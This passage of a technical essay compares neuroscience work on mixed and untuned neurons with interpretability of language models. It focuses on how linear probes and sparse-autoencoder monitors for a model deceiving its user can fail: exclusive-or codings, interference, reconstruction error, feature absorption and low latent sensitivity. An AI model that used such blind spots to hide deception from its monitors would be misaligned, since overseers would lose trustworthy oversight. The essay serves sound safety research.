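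Nonlinear mixing grew during each session as the monkeys learned where squares tended to appear, which suggests a link to learning. But it was no weaker on trials the monkeys got wrong. This conflicts with the results in mice and with Rigotti and colleagues' finding that the dimensionality of population activity collapsed on errors. Dang and colleagues conclude that nonlinear mixing has a somewhat limited role, but caution that it was already so rare that a further drop would have been hard to detect. The choice of variables may explain part of the disagreement. Kira and colleagues measured the combination that determined the reward, while a change in preferred location is less closely tied to the right answer.

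Correlated variables can also make pure neurons look mixed. A neuron that responds to running will seem to respond to speed as well. *INTENSE* (Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues, 2026) tested hippocampal neurons from 16 freely exploring mice against 17 behavioural variables. At first, 1,480 neurons appeared to respond to more than one variable (counting a neuron separately in each session). Accounting for relationships among the variables left 868, so these relationships explained 41% of the apparent mixing. The correction works only for measured variables. Vaccari and colleagues also point out that a mixed neuron can look pure if it has not been tested on enough variables.

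These disputes don't affect the exclusive-or argument, which rests on algebra, but they undermine the stronger claim that complex behaviour always depends on widespread nonlinear mixing.

### Labelling units and reading populations

Researchers can label individual neurons by finding what each responds to, or they can read a population by starting with a variable and looking for a combination of neurons that recovers it. The second method can work well in a network where the first works badly, so the number of unlabeled neurons overstates how much of a model's activity a monitor has to miss. Features are usually spread across many neurons, and a feature-based monitor can use a well-understood feature even if none of the neurons contributing to it has a label.

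*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three methods for finding neurons specific to one language all fail to find any for Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B. They fail because 93.3% of the neurons associated with Chinese are shared with other languages, and more than half of the total belong to a group shared with Japanese. The failed searches therefore don't show that the model has no neurons for Chinese or that it is hiding them. Similarly, failure to label a neuron is not evidence of concealment.

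Some neurons may remain hard to label even in larger models. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) separates "Rosetta neurons", which have close counterparts in other models, from the rest. As language models grow, the Rosetta neurons become more selective about which words they promote, while the other neurons stay close to zero on the same measure of selectivity. Those other neurons might still be selective for something other than individual words.

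Like any probe, though, a readout finds only the variable someone trained it to find. Five yes/no variables give 32 cases, which can be split into two groups in more than four billion ways. In a richly mixed population, a linear readout could recover any of these splits, and nothing about the population indicates which ones matter. An SAE has the advantage of producing candidate directions before anyone has named a variable.

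A linear readout can also fail when the information is present. Let a mean "the model is deceiving the user" and b mean some unrelated fact about the conversation that is true half the time. Suppose one neuron codes b and another codes the exclusive-or of a and b. Together they determine a exactly. But neither neuron's average activity changes with a, so each looks untuned to deception. The average of any weighted sum of the two doesn't change either, so a linear probe for deception fails. The model's next layer is nonlinear and could still recover a. So could a nonlinear probe, or two linear probes, one for conversations where b is true and one for the others. The recordings from animals give no reason to think that networks make information unreadable to linear probes in this way, but mixed selectivity makes it possible.

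Language models contain readable exclusive-ors, including some with no obvious purpose. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a discussion among alignment researchers, describes experiments in which linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B recovered such combinations. One was whether exactly one of the words "true" and "banana" appeared in a text. A participant suggested that these signals are a by-product of interference. If an attention head helps to write two features, it may contribute less to each when both are present, and a probe can detect the small difference.

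Such by-products could mislead a monitor. Suppose b is false in every conversation used to train a deception probe. Then a and the exclusive-or of a and b are identical in the training data, and the probe may rely on both. If they are equally strong, its score is:

a + (a XOR b)

When b is false, the score is 2 for deception and 0 for honesty. When b is true, the score is 1 in both cases, so the probe can't tell them apart. Probes often do transfer to new kinds of text, probably because the signals for such combinations are much weaker than those for ordinary features. Still, it would be sensible to vary the training conversations in ways that seem irrelevant to deception.

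Kira and colleagues compared trials in which mice received identical cues but made different choices, which separated neurons that followed the choice from neurons that followed the cues. A similar check for a language model could use repeated runs of the same prompt in which the model sometimes deceives the user and sometimes doesn't. A probe that separates these runs can't be relying on the topic of the prompt.

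Whether the probe would catch a new kind of deception depends on how the population represents deception. The mixed neurons in mice worked like a look-up table, with separate neurons for each learned combination of cues, and might not help with new colours. But *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that a readout of monkeys' "same or different" judgements also worked on pairs of numbers it had not encountered. A deception probe would generalise similarly if different kinds of deception shared a direction in the model's activations. If each kind were represented separately, the probe would miss any that were absent from its training examples.

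## Untuned neurons and what they contribute

Mixed neurons respond to combinations of variables, but other neurons fire at about the same average rate whatever the experimenter changes. Neuroscientists call these neurons untuned (some papers say "non-classically responsive") and for a long time mostly left them out of their analyses. They are probably the closest thing in a brain to a model component that nobody can label.

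Untuned neurons can still matter in at least three ways. They can share noise with tuned neurons, which lets a decoder subtract that noise from the tuned neurons' signals. They can carry information in the timing of their spikes. They can also help keep the network's activity in the range where the tuned neurons work properly.

### Cancelling shared noise

Take one neuron that fires faster when a tone is playing and a second neuron that ignores the tone. Their activities on a single trial, relative to their resting levels, are:

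x = Δs + n₁

y = n₂

Here s is 1 if the tone is playing and 0 if it isn't, and Δ is how much the tone raises the first neuron's activity. The fluctuations n₁ and n₂ each have mean zero and variance σ², and their correlation is ρ. Since y doesn't depend on the tone, the second neuron by itself is useless for detecting it.

Discriminability, written d′, measures how well a quantity separates two cases. It is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For the tuned neuron alone:

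d′² = Δ² / σ²

But y contains a clue about n₁, so a reader can do better by computing x − ky for some weight k. The difference between the averages is still Δ, because y is the same on average with and without the tone. The variance of the noise becomes σ²(1 − 2kρ + k²), which is smallest when k = ρ. At that weight the variance is σ²(1 − ρ²), so:

d′² = Δ² / (σ²(1 − ρ²))

If Δ = σ and ρ = 0.8, d′ rises from 1 to 1.67. If the noise is normally distributed and the cases are equally common, the best possible accuracy rises from about 69% to 80%. A microphone that picks up only background noise can improve a recording of a voice in the same way.

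Real correlations are much weaker. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2020), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, give 0.1 as a typical value for neurons in the retina and cortex. At ρ = 0.1, the untuned neuron raises d′ only from 1 to 1.005. The benefit is much larger in groups, because averaging many neurons removes their private noise and leaves the noise they share. They calculate that d′² for 100 identically tuned neurons with this correlation is about 9, compared with 100 if their noise were independent, and that 1,000 neurons raise it only to 10.

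The same arithmetic applies to groups that include untuned neurons. In the table below, every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.1, the tone shifts each tuned neuron by one standard deviation, and the reader uses the best possible weights.

| Population | d′ |
|---|---|
| 100 tuned neurons | 3.0 |
| 200 tuned neurons | 3.1 |
| 100 tuned and 100 untuned | 7.6 |
| 50 tuned and 50 untuned | 5.5 |
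| 50 tuned and 50 with the opposite preference | 10.5 |

Adding 100 untuned neurons helps far more than adding another 100 tuned ones, and even replacing half of the tuned neurons with untuned ones raises d′ by about 80%. Zylberberg's *Untuned but not irrelevant* identifies conditions under which such replacements make a neural code more informative, and shows that the benefit doesn't depend on weak tuning that experimenters overlooked. Neurons tuned the opposite way, which fire less when the tone plays, do better still, because subtracting their activity removes noise and adds signal. So untuned neurons are more useful here than redundant tuned neurons, but not than tuned neurons in general.

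Shared noise isn't always helpful when both neurons are tuned. If the tone shifts the two neurons by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the formula becomes:

d′² = (Δ₁² + Δ₂² − 2ρΔ₁Δ₂) / (σ²(1 − ρ²))

When the second neuron responds half as strongly as the first, a positive correlation lowers d′ unless ρ exceeds 0.8. This fits the conclusion of *Strong, but not Weak, Noise Correlations are Beneficial for Population Coding* (Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues, 2025). If the second neuron is untuned, Δ₂ is zero and the harmful term disappears, so any correlation raises d′, at least if the reader knows the correlation.

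Recordings from monkeys remembering a location support the idea. According to *Correlated variability modifies working memory fidelity in primate prefrontal neuronal ensembles* (2017), a linear decoder nearly reached its best performance with a fairly small group of prefrontal neurons. The best small groups often contained neurons that were poorly selective for the remembered location but improved decoding through their correlations with the others. Poorly selective neurons may still be somewhat tuned, though, and correlations made decoding worse in some groups.

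The human brain also seems to have the necessary ingredients. *Control of working memory by phase–amplitude coupling of human hippocampal neurons* reports that neurons linked to the interplay of slow and fast brain rhythms fluctuated together with neurons that respond to particular categories, even when the rhythm-linked neurons did not respond to categories themselves.

Whether brains exploit these correlations is less clear. The best weights depend on the noise and on which two cases the animal has to tell apart. Ni, Huang and colleagues (2022) hypothesize in *A general decoding strategy explains the relationship between behavior and correlated variability* that observers instead use a single set of weights for every stimulus. An observer who did this would cancel less of the noise than is possible.

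The correlation between two neurons can itself carry information. Imagine two neurons whose average rates stay constant, but whose activity rises and falls together when a cue appears on the left and moves in opposite directions when it appears on the right. Neither neuron alone indicates the side, nor does any weighted sum of their average rates, but the product of their deviations from those averages does. Kim, Panichello and Moore looked for such pairs among 8,225 units in the prefrontal cortex of three monkeys in *Condition-Dependent Noise Correlations without Condition-Dependent Spike Counts* (2026). Pairs whose correlation changed with the cue's location were about as common among non-selective neurons as among selective ones.

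Kim and colleagues removed the most useful neurons from a decoder until its accuracy fell to chance, and classed the remaining neurons as non-selective. Some of these may still have been weakly tuned. It is also not known how much another brain area could learn from the correlations. The number of training trials a decoder needs to estimate them all grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons.

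### Information in spike timing

A neuron's average firing rate can stay constant while the pattern of its spikes changes. Suppose a neuron fires ten spikes a second after every tone. After the target tone, its spikes come 100 milliseconds apart, and after any other tone, the gaps alternate between 50 and 150 milliseconds. An experimenter who averages the firing rate over many trials will call this neuron untuned, even though a single gap identifies the target.

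In *Spike-timing-dependent ensemble encoding by non-classically responsive cortical neurons*, Insanally, Carcea and colleagues (2019) looked for information of this kind in rats. The rats earned food by poking their noses into a port after a 4 kHz tone and had to avoid doing so after six other tones. The researchers recorded 103 neurons in the auditory cortex and 74 in a frontal area. Drugs that inactivated either area made the rats worse at the task. Yet 107 of the 177 neurons (60%) neither changed their average firing rate after a tone nor gradually ramped it up or down during the trial.

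To read the untuned neurons, Insanally and colleagues built a decoder from the gaps between spikes. They first collected the gaps from a set of training trials, separately for target and non-target tones, and smoothed each collection into a probability curve. Because a neuron's behaviour may change over a trial, they did this for one-second windows that moved forward in steps of 100 milliseconds. The decoder then started each new trial with even odds and updated them after every gap:

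odds of target = product over all gaps of p(gap | target) / p(gap | non-target)

If two gaps are each 1.2 times as likely after the target tone, the odds become 1.44 to 1, which is a probability of 59%. In one published example, the decoder ended the trial at 61%. The differences between the curves were small and followed no simple rule. For one auditory neuron, gaps of 50 to 100 milliseconds suggested the target, while shorter and longer gaps both suggested another tone.

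About 26% of the untuned neurons carried significant information about the tone, compared with 56% of the other neurons. About 30% carried significant information about whether the rat would respond, compared with 61% of the others. Some untuned neurons are therefore informative, but the decoder found no significant information in most of them. Insanally and colleagues checked that the result was not an artefact by drawing gaps at random from the whole session, and separately by shuffling the trial labels.

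The gaps are closely related to the firing rate, so a separate timing code would require them to carry information that the rate does not. A conventional decoder based on how the average rate changes over the trial did worse than the gap decoder overall. For untuned neurons, the gap decoder's advantage was clear in the auditory cortex but not statistically significant in the frontal area, so the evidence for a separate timing code is mixed.

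Untuned neurons did have some connection to behaviour. The activity of groups of neurons could be used to predict when a rat was about to make a mistake, and the predictions improved when more of the group's neurons were untuned. In groups of mostly untuned frontal neurons, the same gaps briefly came to indicate "target" across the group shortly after the tone, but only on trials the rat got right.

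Insanally and colleagues also applied the gap decoder to recordings from an older experiment, in which rats heard two sounds at once and had to respond to the location of one or the pitch of the other, depending on the current rule. The earlier analysis had focused on neurons whose firing rate before the sounds differed between the two rules. Using the gap decoder, Insanally and colleagues found more information about the rule in the neurons whose rate did not differ.

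None of this shows that other neurons use the gaps, because a decoder can find information that the brain never uses, just as a probe can find information that a language model never uses. But other neurons plausibly could use them, since Insanally and colleagues found cells whose responses to the same input pattern differed in timing but not much in overall rate.

### Keeping a network in its working range

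Researchers have to disturb untuned neurons to learn what they do rather than what information they contain. This is hard in an animal, where tuned and untuned neurons lie side by side, but easy in a simulation. *Contributions of cortical neuron firing patterns, synaptic connectivity, and plasticity* (Insanally, Albanna and colleagues, 2024) describes networks of 1,000 spiking units trained on a version of the rats' task. In each network, 200 units received the tone and 600 others fed a readout, which had to rise after the target tone and otherwise stay at its baseline. Random recurrent connections among the units let activity circulate, and these connections strengthened or weakened according to the timing of spikes in the two units they joined.

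The trained networks contained both responsive and unresponsive units, in proportions similar to those in the rats. Insanally and colleagues ranked the 600 output units by how much their firing rate changed from its baseline:

modulation = √((stimulus rate − baseline rate)² + (choice rate − baseline rate)²)

The researchers then silenced units from either end of the ranking by cutting the units' connections to the readout and replacing the spikes sent to other units with random spikes at the same average rate. They also tested each change alone. Performance is again measured by d′, which here compares how often the network responded to the target with how often it wrongly responded to other tones.

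| Disturbance | Change in d′, least responsive units | Change in d′, most responsive units |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of output units, all connections | −1.58 | −0.92 |
| 10%, connections to the readout only | −1.24 | −0.57 |
| 10%, connections to other units only | −0.74 | −0.43 |
| 50%, all connections | −2.27 | −2.61 |
| 50%, connections to other units only | −1.7 | −1.5 |

Silencing the 60 least responsive units lowered d′ by 1.58, considerably more than the 0.92 drop from silencing the 60 most responsive ones. The difference in accuracy is more modest. The networks typically had a d′ of about 4.5, which corresponds to 99% correct for an unbiased responder. Silencing the least responsive units would reduce this to about 93%, and silencing the most responsive ones would reduce it to about 96%. When the researchers silenced half of the output units, losing the more responsive half was slightly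 worse.

The type of damage also differed. Silencing the least responsive half shifted the readout's baseline by 0.47, compared with −0.25 for the most responsive half. Silencing the most responsive half caused slightly larger errors during the choice period (0.48 against 0.44). Insanally and colleagues conclude that the unresponsive units keep the network's activity within the region useful for the task, while the responsive units drive the activity within that region.

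Part of the baseline shift may have a simpler explanation. The readout is a weighted sum of the output units' activity, and a unit with a constant rate adds the same amount on every trial. Cutting its connection shifts the readout by that amount, whatever the tone. This is essentially the problem with zero ablation that Li and Janson identified in language models. The damage partly reflects the loss of a constant, which a different response threshold might compensate for. The unresponsive units in the simulation also fired slightly more than the responsive ones (16.1 spikes per second against 14.1), so cutting them removed a larger constant. In rats and mice, by contrast, untuned neurons fire less than tuned ones or at about the same rate.

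The random spikes used to disturb only the connections to other units preserved the average rate, so the loss of a fixed offset can't explain the damage. Disturbing the unresponsive units' connections did more damage than disturbing those of the responsive units, at every number of units tested. It also made the remaining units less responsive to the task. So the timing of the unresponsive units' spikes helped sustain the tuned activity elsewhere in the network, which is the best evidence that these units do more than supply a fixed offset.

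Timing-dependent learning made more units unresponsive and raised d′ from 3.52 to 4.49, but having more unresponsive units does not by itself improve a network. When the researchers randomly rewired the trained network's connections and retrained the readout, about as many units were unresponsive as before, but d′ was only 3.67. The improvement therefore depended on the detailed pattern of connections, not just the mix of units.

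Evidence from living animals is less direct. In *Dynamic gating of perceptual flexibility by non-classically responsive cortical neurons*, Toth, Sidleck and colleagues (2024) trained mice to lick after one tone and ignore another, then switched which tone earned a reward. They recorded 1,327 neurons in the auditory cortex during training. The number of untuned neurons rose by about a quarter while the mice were improving fastest, both in the original task and after the switch. Mice that only listened to the tones showed no such change.

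During rapid learning, groups that mixed tuned and untuned neurons gave the most accurate readings of which tone had played, but early in training, groups of mostly tuned neurons did best. Whether untuned neurons helped therefore depended on the stage of learning, which makes it harder to state a general rule about what they are for.

Toth and colleagues then used light to silence the input that the auditory cortex receives from the secondary motor cortex, a region involved in planning movements. This changed the untuned neurons' responsiveness by 132% and the tuned neurons' by only 18%. The mice learned to lick after the newly rewarded tone but kept licking after the old one. They finished with a d′ of about zero, compared with 2.0 in control mice.

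Normally, the untuned neurons' fluctuations became more correlated during rapid learning, so the population had fewer independent patterns of activity. Silencing the motor input reversed this. Toth and colleagues suggest that the untuned neurons confine the network to a set of states in which new associations can form, which resembles the boundary-setting role in the simulation. But the experiment silenced an input to the auditory cortex, not the untuned neurons themselves. Losing that input might have impaired learning in some other way and changed the untuned neurons only as a side effect.

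### Untuned to what?

"Untuned" describes a neuron in relation to the variables someone tested. Insanally and colleagues note that their untuned neurons might respond to other sounds or in other tasks. In the mice that Toth and colleagues studied, mouth movements changed the activity of both tuned and untuned neurons, so some neurons untuned to tones were tuned to something else. One neuron that Kim and colleagues recorded distinguished between locations while the cue was visible and again as the monkey moved its eyes, but not during the delay in between.

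Whether a neuron counts as tuned can depend on its inputs at the time. When Toth and colleagues silenced the motor input, some untuned neurons began to respond to the tones. These neurons had evidently already been receiving information about the tones, or at least had been able to receive it, while other signals suppressed their responses.

In *Functional triplet motifs underlie accurate predictions of single-trial responses*, Dechery and MacLean (2018) measured how closely such neurons are tied to the tuned neurons around them. They showed mice stripes moving in 12 directions and recorded 4,535 neurons in the visual cortex. About two-thirds responded to the stripes. They called a neuron untuned if it responded but had no significant preference for a direction or orientation. Untuned neurons were about as active as tuned ones.

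Even a strongly tuned neuron's activity varied a great deal between showings of the same stripes, and its tuning explained only a small part of that variation. Dechery and MacLean predicted its moment-to-moment activity much better from the activity of other neurons in the area, both tuned and untuned. This held after they accounted for the stimulus and for fluctuations across the whole population, such as the rise in activity when a mouse runs. A follow-up study, *Network Analysis of Murine Cortical Dynamics Implicates Untuned Neurons* (2020), found that untuned neurons occupy central positions in the network of correlations.

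These are correlations, and a central position in such a network doesn't prove that a neuron influences its neighbours. An unmeasured cause, such as a small movement or a change in alertness, could drive both the neuron and its neighbours. Still, the results show that a good deal of activity can be predicted from the rest of the population but would look like random noise to someone who recorded only the tuned neurons.

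In language models, too, whether a neuron appears tuned depends on which variables researchers test. The neurons in Llama that tracked the last digit of a sum looked unrelated to arithmetic until Arora and colleagues sorted the sums by last digit. Before a researcher concludes that a component has no describable role, it makes sense to test it on more variables and in more situations, including ones in which the model is misbehaving.

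### How far the comparison with language models goes

Noise cancelling could have a role in transformers even though they lack the trial-to-trial noise that neurons have. Running a transformer twice on the same text gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, and chance normally enters only when the system picks the next token. But Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke define noise by what an observer sees, as variation in the response to a fixed stimulus, and they explicitly include predictable interference from unrelated activity.

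For a deception monitor, interference could come from the topic, language or style of a conversation. These vary while the level of deception stays the same, and each changes the activity of many components at once. The formula for d′ uses only averages, variances and a correlation, so it works just as well with values calculated across conversations instead of trials.

Superposition creates this situation almost automatically. In the earlier example of three concepts stored in two neurons, neuron 1 is untuned to concept A but can still improve the reading of A. Reading A from neuron 2 alone picks up interference from concept B, which gives −0.5 in neuron 2 and −0.87 in neuron 1. Subtracting 0.58 times neuron 1 from neuron 2 removes that interference.

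The correction makes interference worse when the third concept, C, is present. Concept C gives −0.5 in neuron 2 and 0.87 in neuron 1, so the subtraction doubles its interference from −0.5 to −1. This is a danger for a monitor trained on one range of conversations and used on a wider one. The two-neuron formula gives a similar result. If a probe learns its weights when ρ is 0.8, and ρ then falls to zero in new conversations, its accuracy drops from 80% to 65%. Using the tuned neuron alone would give 69%.

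How a researcher trains a probe determines whether it can use untuned components. The sleeper-agent probe of MacDiarmid and co-workers took its weights from the difference between two averages. Such a probe gives zero weight to a component whose average is the same in both cases, so it can't use that component to cancel interference. A probe trained to minimize classification errors can give the component a nonzero weight. This kind of probe will probably be more accurate on familiar kinds of conversation, but it also depends more on the interference staying the same.

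A sparse autoencoder can cancel some of this interference, because its encoder reads every neuron when it computes the strength of a latent. A feature-based monitor then misses a chance to cancel more, because it ignores any unlabelled latent that rises and falls with the same interference. A classifier that reads all the latents, labelled or not, would avoid this.

In these examples the untuned component contains no information about deception, contrary to what the hidden-danger hypothesis would predict, but leaving it out still makes the monitor less accurate. So if adding undescribed components improves a probe, that doesn't prove they carry a harmful signal. To find out whether they do, a researcher can train a second probe on those components alone. If they only help to cancel interference, that probe should do no better than chance.

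The mathematics of noise cancelling therefore also applies to language models, but we can't tell from animal recordings how much it matters for them in practice. To test this, one could train one probe on all of a model's neurons and another only on those whose average activity differs between honest and deceptive conversations, then compare the two on topics absent from both probes' training data.

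Spike timing has no direct counterpart within a forward pass, since each neuron produces a single number per token. A looser parallel is how that number varies across tokens. A neuron might stay near 1 throughout deceptive text and alternate between 0 and 2 in honest text. Its average activation would be the same in both, as would the average score of any linear probe that read only this neuron. A monitor that averaged activations over a whole response would therefore miss the difference, but one that also measured variance would detect it. The rat experiments are a good reason to check for more than differences in averages, but they are not evidence that language models encode anything this way.

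The regulating role of untuned neurons is also only suggestive for language models. In the spiking network, much of the untuned units' effect came through recurrent connections, which let activity circulate and drift. A language model's forward pass runs through the layers once, although the text the model writes feeds back into it token by token. Components with constant activity can set a level that later layers depend on, as the neurons in Yavuz's experiment on capital cities seem to do. Some neurons in language models also regulate the confidence of predictions. These components resemble the untuned units in the simulation, but the case for them rests on experiments in language models and would be just as strong without any recordings of untuned neurons.

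## The part of the activations that sparse autoencoders fail to rebuild

Language models also have an undescribed part with no counterpart in animal recordings, the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ, where h is the activation and ĥ is the SAE's copy of it. This error lies outside the SAE's dictionary, whereas dense latents are in the dictionary but hard to interpret. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defines dense latents as those active on more than 10% of tokens.

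Researchers usually measure the error by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A perfect copy has an FVU of 0, and an SAE that always outputs h̄ has an FVU of 1. The "variance explained" is 1 − FVU. As an example, take a layer with two neurons and an SAE that has learned to rebuild only the first:

| Token | True activation h | Copy ĥ | Error e | ‖e‖² | ‖h − h̄‖² |
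|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (4, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 17 |
| 2 | (4, −1) | (4, 0) | (0, −1) | 1 | 17 |
| 3 | (−4, 1) | (−4, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 17 |
| 4 | (−4, −1) | (−4, 0) | (0, −1) | 1 | 17 |

The FVU is 1/17, so this SAE explains 94% of the variance. That would be a good score. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65%.

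Now suppose the second neuron is at 1 when the model is deceiving the user and at −1 when it is honest. The SAE gives tokens 1 and 2 exactly the same latents, so no rule applied to the latents can tell the tokens apart, however the latents are labelled. A probe on the second neuron would be right every time. A feature-based monitor has this blind spot because it uses only z and never e. In real models, the blind spot is rarely this complete. The SAE computes z from the same activation, so z may contain some information about e, but the monitor benefits only if a labelled latent carries that information.

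### Splitting the error in two

If the error consists of features that the dictionary has not learned yet, a larger dictionary should eventually pick them up. If it is not made of features, a larger dictionary may never remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find out which is true. They assumed that the error has three sources:

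e = missing features + dense activity + the SAE's own mistakes

Dense activity means anything that a few directions can't capture, such as noise. A typical mistake would be giving a learned feature the wrong strength. Nobody can observe the three sources separately, so Engels and colleagues split the error in a way they could measure. They fitted the matrix B and the constant a that best predict the error from the activation:

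e_lin = B h + a

e_non = e − e_lin

A missing feature should end up in e_lin. If its direction y has length 1 and is at right angles to all the other features, it adds (h · y) y, a linear function of h, to the error. In the example above, copying the second neuron is enough for B to predict the whole error. Many of the SAE's mistakes, such as cutting off a weak latent at its threshold, are not linear functions of h and should end up mostly in e_non.

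Engels and colleagues used public SAEs for two sizes of Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted each map on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The maps predicted about half of the error vector, with a range of 15% to 72% across SAEs. These figures average the score over the vector's coordinates, so they are not exactly shares of the total error. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with h. Shrinkage would also produce a linear error, since an SAE that rebuilds everything at 90% strength leaves 0.1h behind, but the similarity would then be near 1.

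This suggests that missing features make up a good part of the error. The errors from larger dictionaries were also less predictable, as we would expect if those dictionaries had picked up some of the missing features. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a linear map can also predict some kinds of dense activity.

The size of the error was even more predictable. A single weighted sum of the activation's coordinates explained 70% to 95% of the variation in ‖e‖², which Engels and colleagues summarise as over 90%. Missing features would explain this as well. Suppose two features at right angles are missing, and they have strengths 2 and 3 when active. The squared error is then 4, 9 or 13, depending on which are active. A weighted sum that multiplies the first feature's strength by 2 and the second's by 3 gives the same values. The size of e_non was noticeably harder to predict, which suggests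 that it contains fewer missing features.

Other findings fit the missing-features account less well. Engels and colleagues found that a small SAE's squared error on each token, multiplied by a constant, predicted a larger SAE's error on the same token well. Mostly the same contexts stayed difficult, whereas if the larger dictionary were only filling gaps, the error should fall sharply on tokens where a gap had been filled and hardly change elsewhere. A larger dictionary may therefore add little monitoring coverage where the smaller one was weakest.

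In the middle layers they studied most closely, e_non also stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. Almost all the improvement came from a drop in e_lin. This is their best evidence that something other than missing features is involved. However, e_non shrank somewhat in other layers, and allowing more active latents reduced it.

Engels and colleagues suspect that even a constant e_non comes mostly from the SAE's own mistakes rather than from the model. To check whether their method could detect such mistakes, they used an SAE's output as a stand-in for real activations, since its features were known. They added noise either to these activations, to imitate dense activity, or to the SAE's reconstruction of them, to imitate mistakes. Their estimates of the two amounts of noise had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the true amounts.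 However, the method failed on activations built from random directions, so it relies on features having realistic structure.

There is also some evidence against this explanation. Engels and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with a slower search for the best latents. This lowered the FVU by 3–5% but left e_non almost unchanged, even though a better choice of latents should have corrected at least some mistakes.

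They then trained new SAEs on the two parts of one SAE's error. The SAE trained on e_non had an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for e_lin, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. They would probably be much larger if e_lin consisted mainly of features and e_non contained almost none.

Finally, Engels and colleagues replaced h with ĥ inside the model, which made its predictions worse, and then added back either e_lin or e_non. Each part improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size, though e_lin may have helped slightly more. Leaving out e_non therefore harms the predictions, but the experiment doesn't show what e_non is. Adding it back would help whether it contained missing features, contained dense activity, or only corrected the SAE's mistakes.

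### Missing features and narrower dictionaries

SAEs certainly miss some features. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, cite an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them. So when an SAE has no latent for a concept, that is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

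A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and most of them come to represent whatever is common in its training text. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs of the same sizes as the public Gemma SAEs, but only on medical text, about 50 million tokens of exam questions and research summaries. Their SAEs explained 15–20% more variance. The remaining error was smaller and harder to predict linearly, as one would expect if the extra latents had captured features that were previously missing. The medical SAEs had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for taste sensations, while the general-purpose SAE had latents for the word "often" and for "a" and "an".

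The obvious application to monitoring is to train an SAE on conversations that involve deception, refusals or attempted sabotage. O'Neill et al. cite work by Kissane et al. in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text had no features for refusal, while SAEs trained on chats did. However, a specialised SAE has to leave something out, and its designers have to guess what kinds of text will matter. It would also leave most of e_non in place.

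### Curved structure

Part of the reconstruction error may come from the shape of the activations. An SAE's straight directions work poorly if a concept varies along a surface that curves through many dimensions. A flat approximation fits well near the point where it touches the surface, but at a distance s from that point it misses by about κs²/2, where κ is the curvature. To halve s, the SAE's dictionary has to cover the surface with patches half as wide, which takes twice as many patches on a curve but about 1,000 times as many on a ten-dimensional surface.

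*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 150 artificial surfaces. SAEs rebuilt the flat surfaces almost perfectly. On the curved ones, a surface's number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, while its curvature mostly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary.

Zaher and colleagues also analysed 844 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Larger dictionaries helped less in layers where the activations were more curved, and curvature predicted this better than the layer's depth did. Even in the layers where larger dictionaries help more, the error falls slowly. In an earlier fit for GPT-4, which they use for comparison, the removable part of the error shrinks as (number of latents)^−0.181, so a dictionary ten times as large removes only about a third of it.

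It is less certain that real models have an error that no dictionary can remove. Zaher and colleagues could estimate this error floor in only six layers. The floor was higher in layers with more curvature, but six layers are too few to settle the question. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that curvature doesn't necessarily imply a floor, since more latents can approximate a curve more finely. Curved structure can also be meaningful. The survey describes a model that keeps count of characters along a curved path, which people can describe, though not as a single direction.

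### Labelled features that fail to activate

A larger dictionary leaves less error, but its labelled features can become less reliable as detectors. Absorption, the failure in which a specific latent takes over from a general one, can occur even when the error is zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* sets out the arithmetic, from work by Chanin and co-workers. Suppose direction u means "harmful request" and direction v means "about explosives", with u and v at right angles. In this example v appears only in harmful requests, so the activation is u + v for an explosives request and u for any other harmful request. Two dictionaries can rebuild both perfectly:

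| | Direction of latent 1 | Direction of latent 2 | Total activity on an explosives request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | u | v | 2 |
| Absorbing | u | u + v | 1 |

The penalty on total activity favours the absorbing dictionary, in which latent 1 stays at zero on explosives requests. People who looked at the passages that activate latent 1 most would still label it "harmful request", because every one of those passages would be a harmful request. A monitor that relied on that label would miss every request about explosives, even though the dictionary has an FVU of 0.

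In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this kind of miss happens, whatever its cause. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated the latent and asked for ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that also activate it. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million, so the miss rate roughly doubled, from 7% to 14%.

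Some latents with clear labels still had low sensitivity. Among 1,347 latents with highly accurate labels in one of the largest SAEs, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare them with the originals without knowing which were which. The judges rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it.

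These averages may be too favourable for safety monitoring. The test included only latents that activated at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and did not need a long context. These filters removed 79% of the latents in the million-latent SAEs. A latent for deception would probably activate rarely and might well depend on a long context.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

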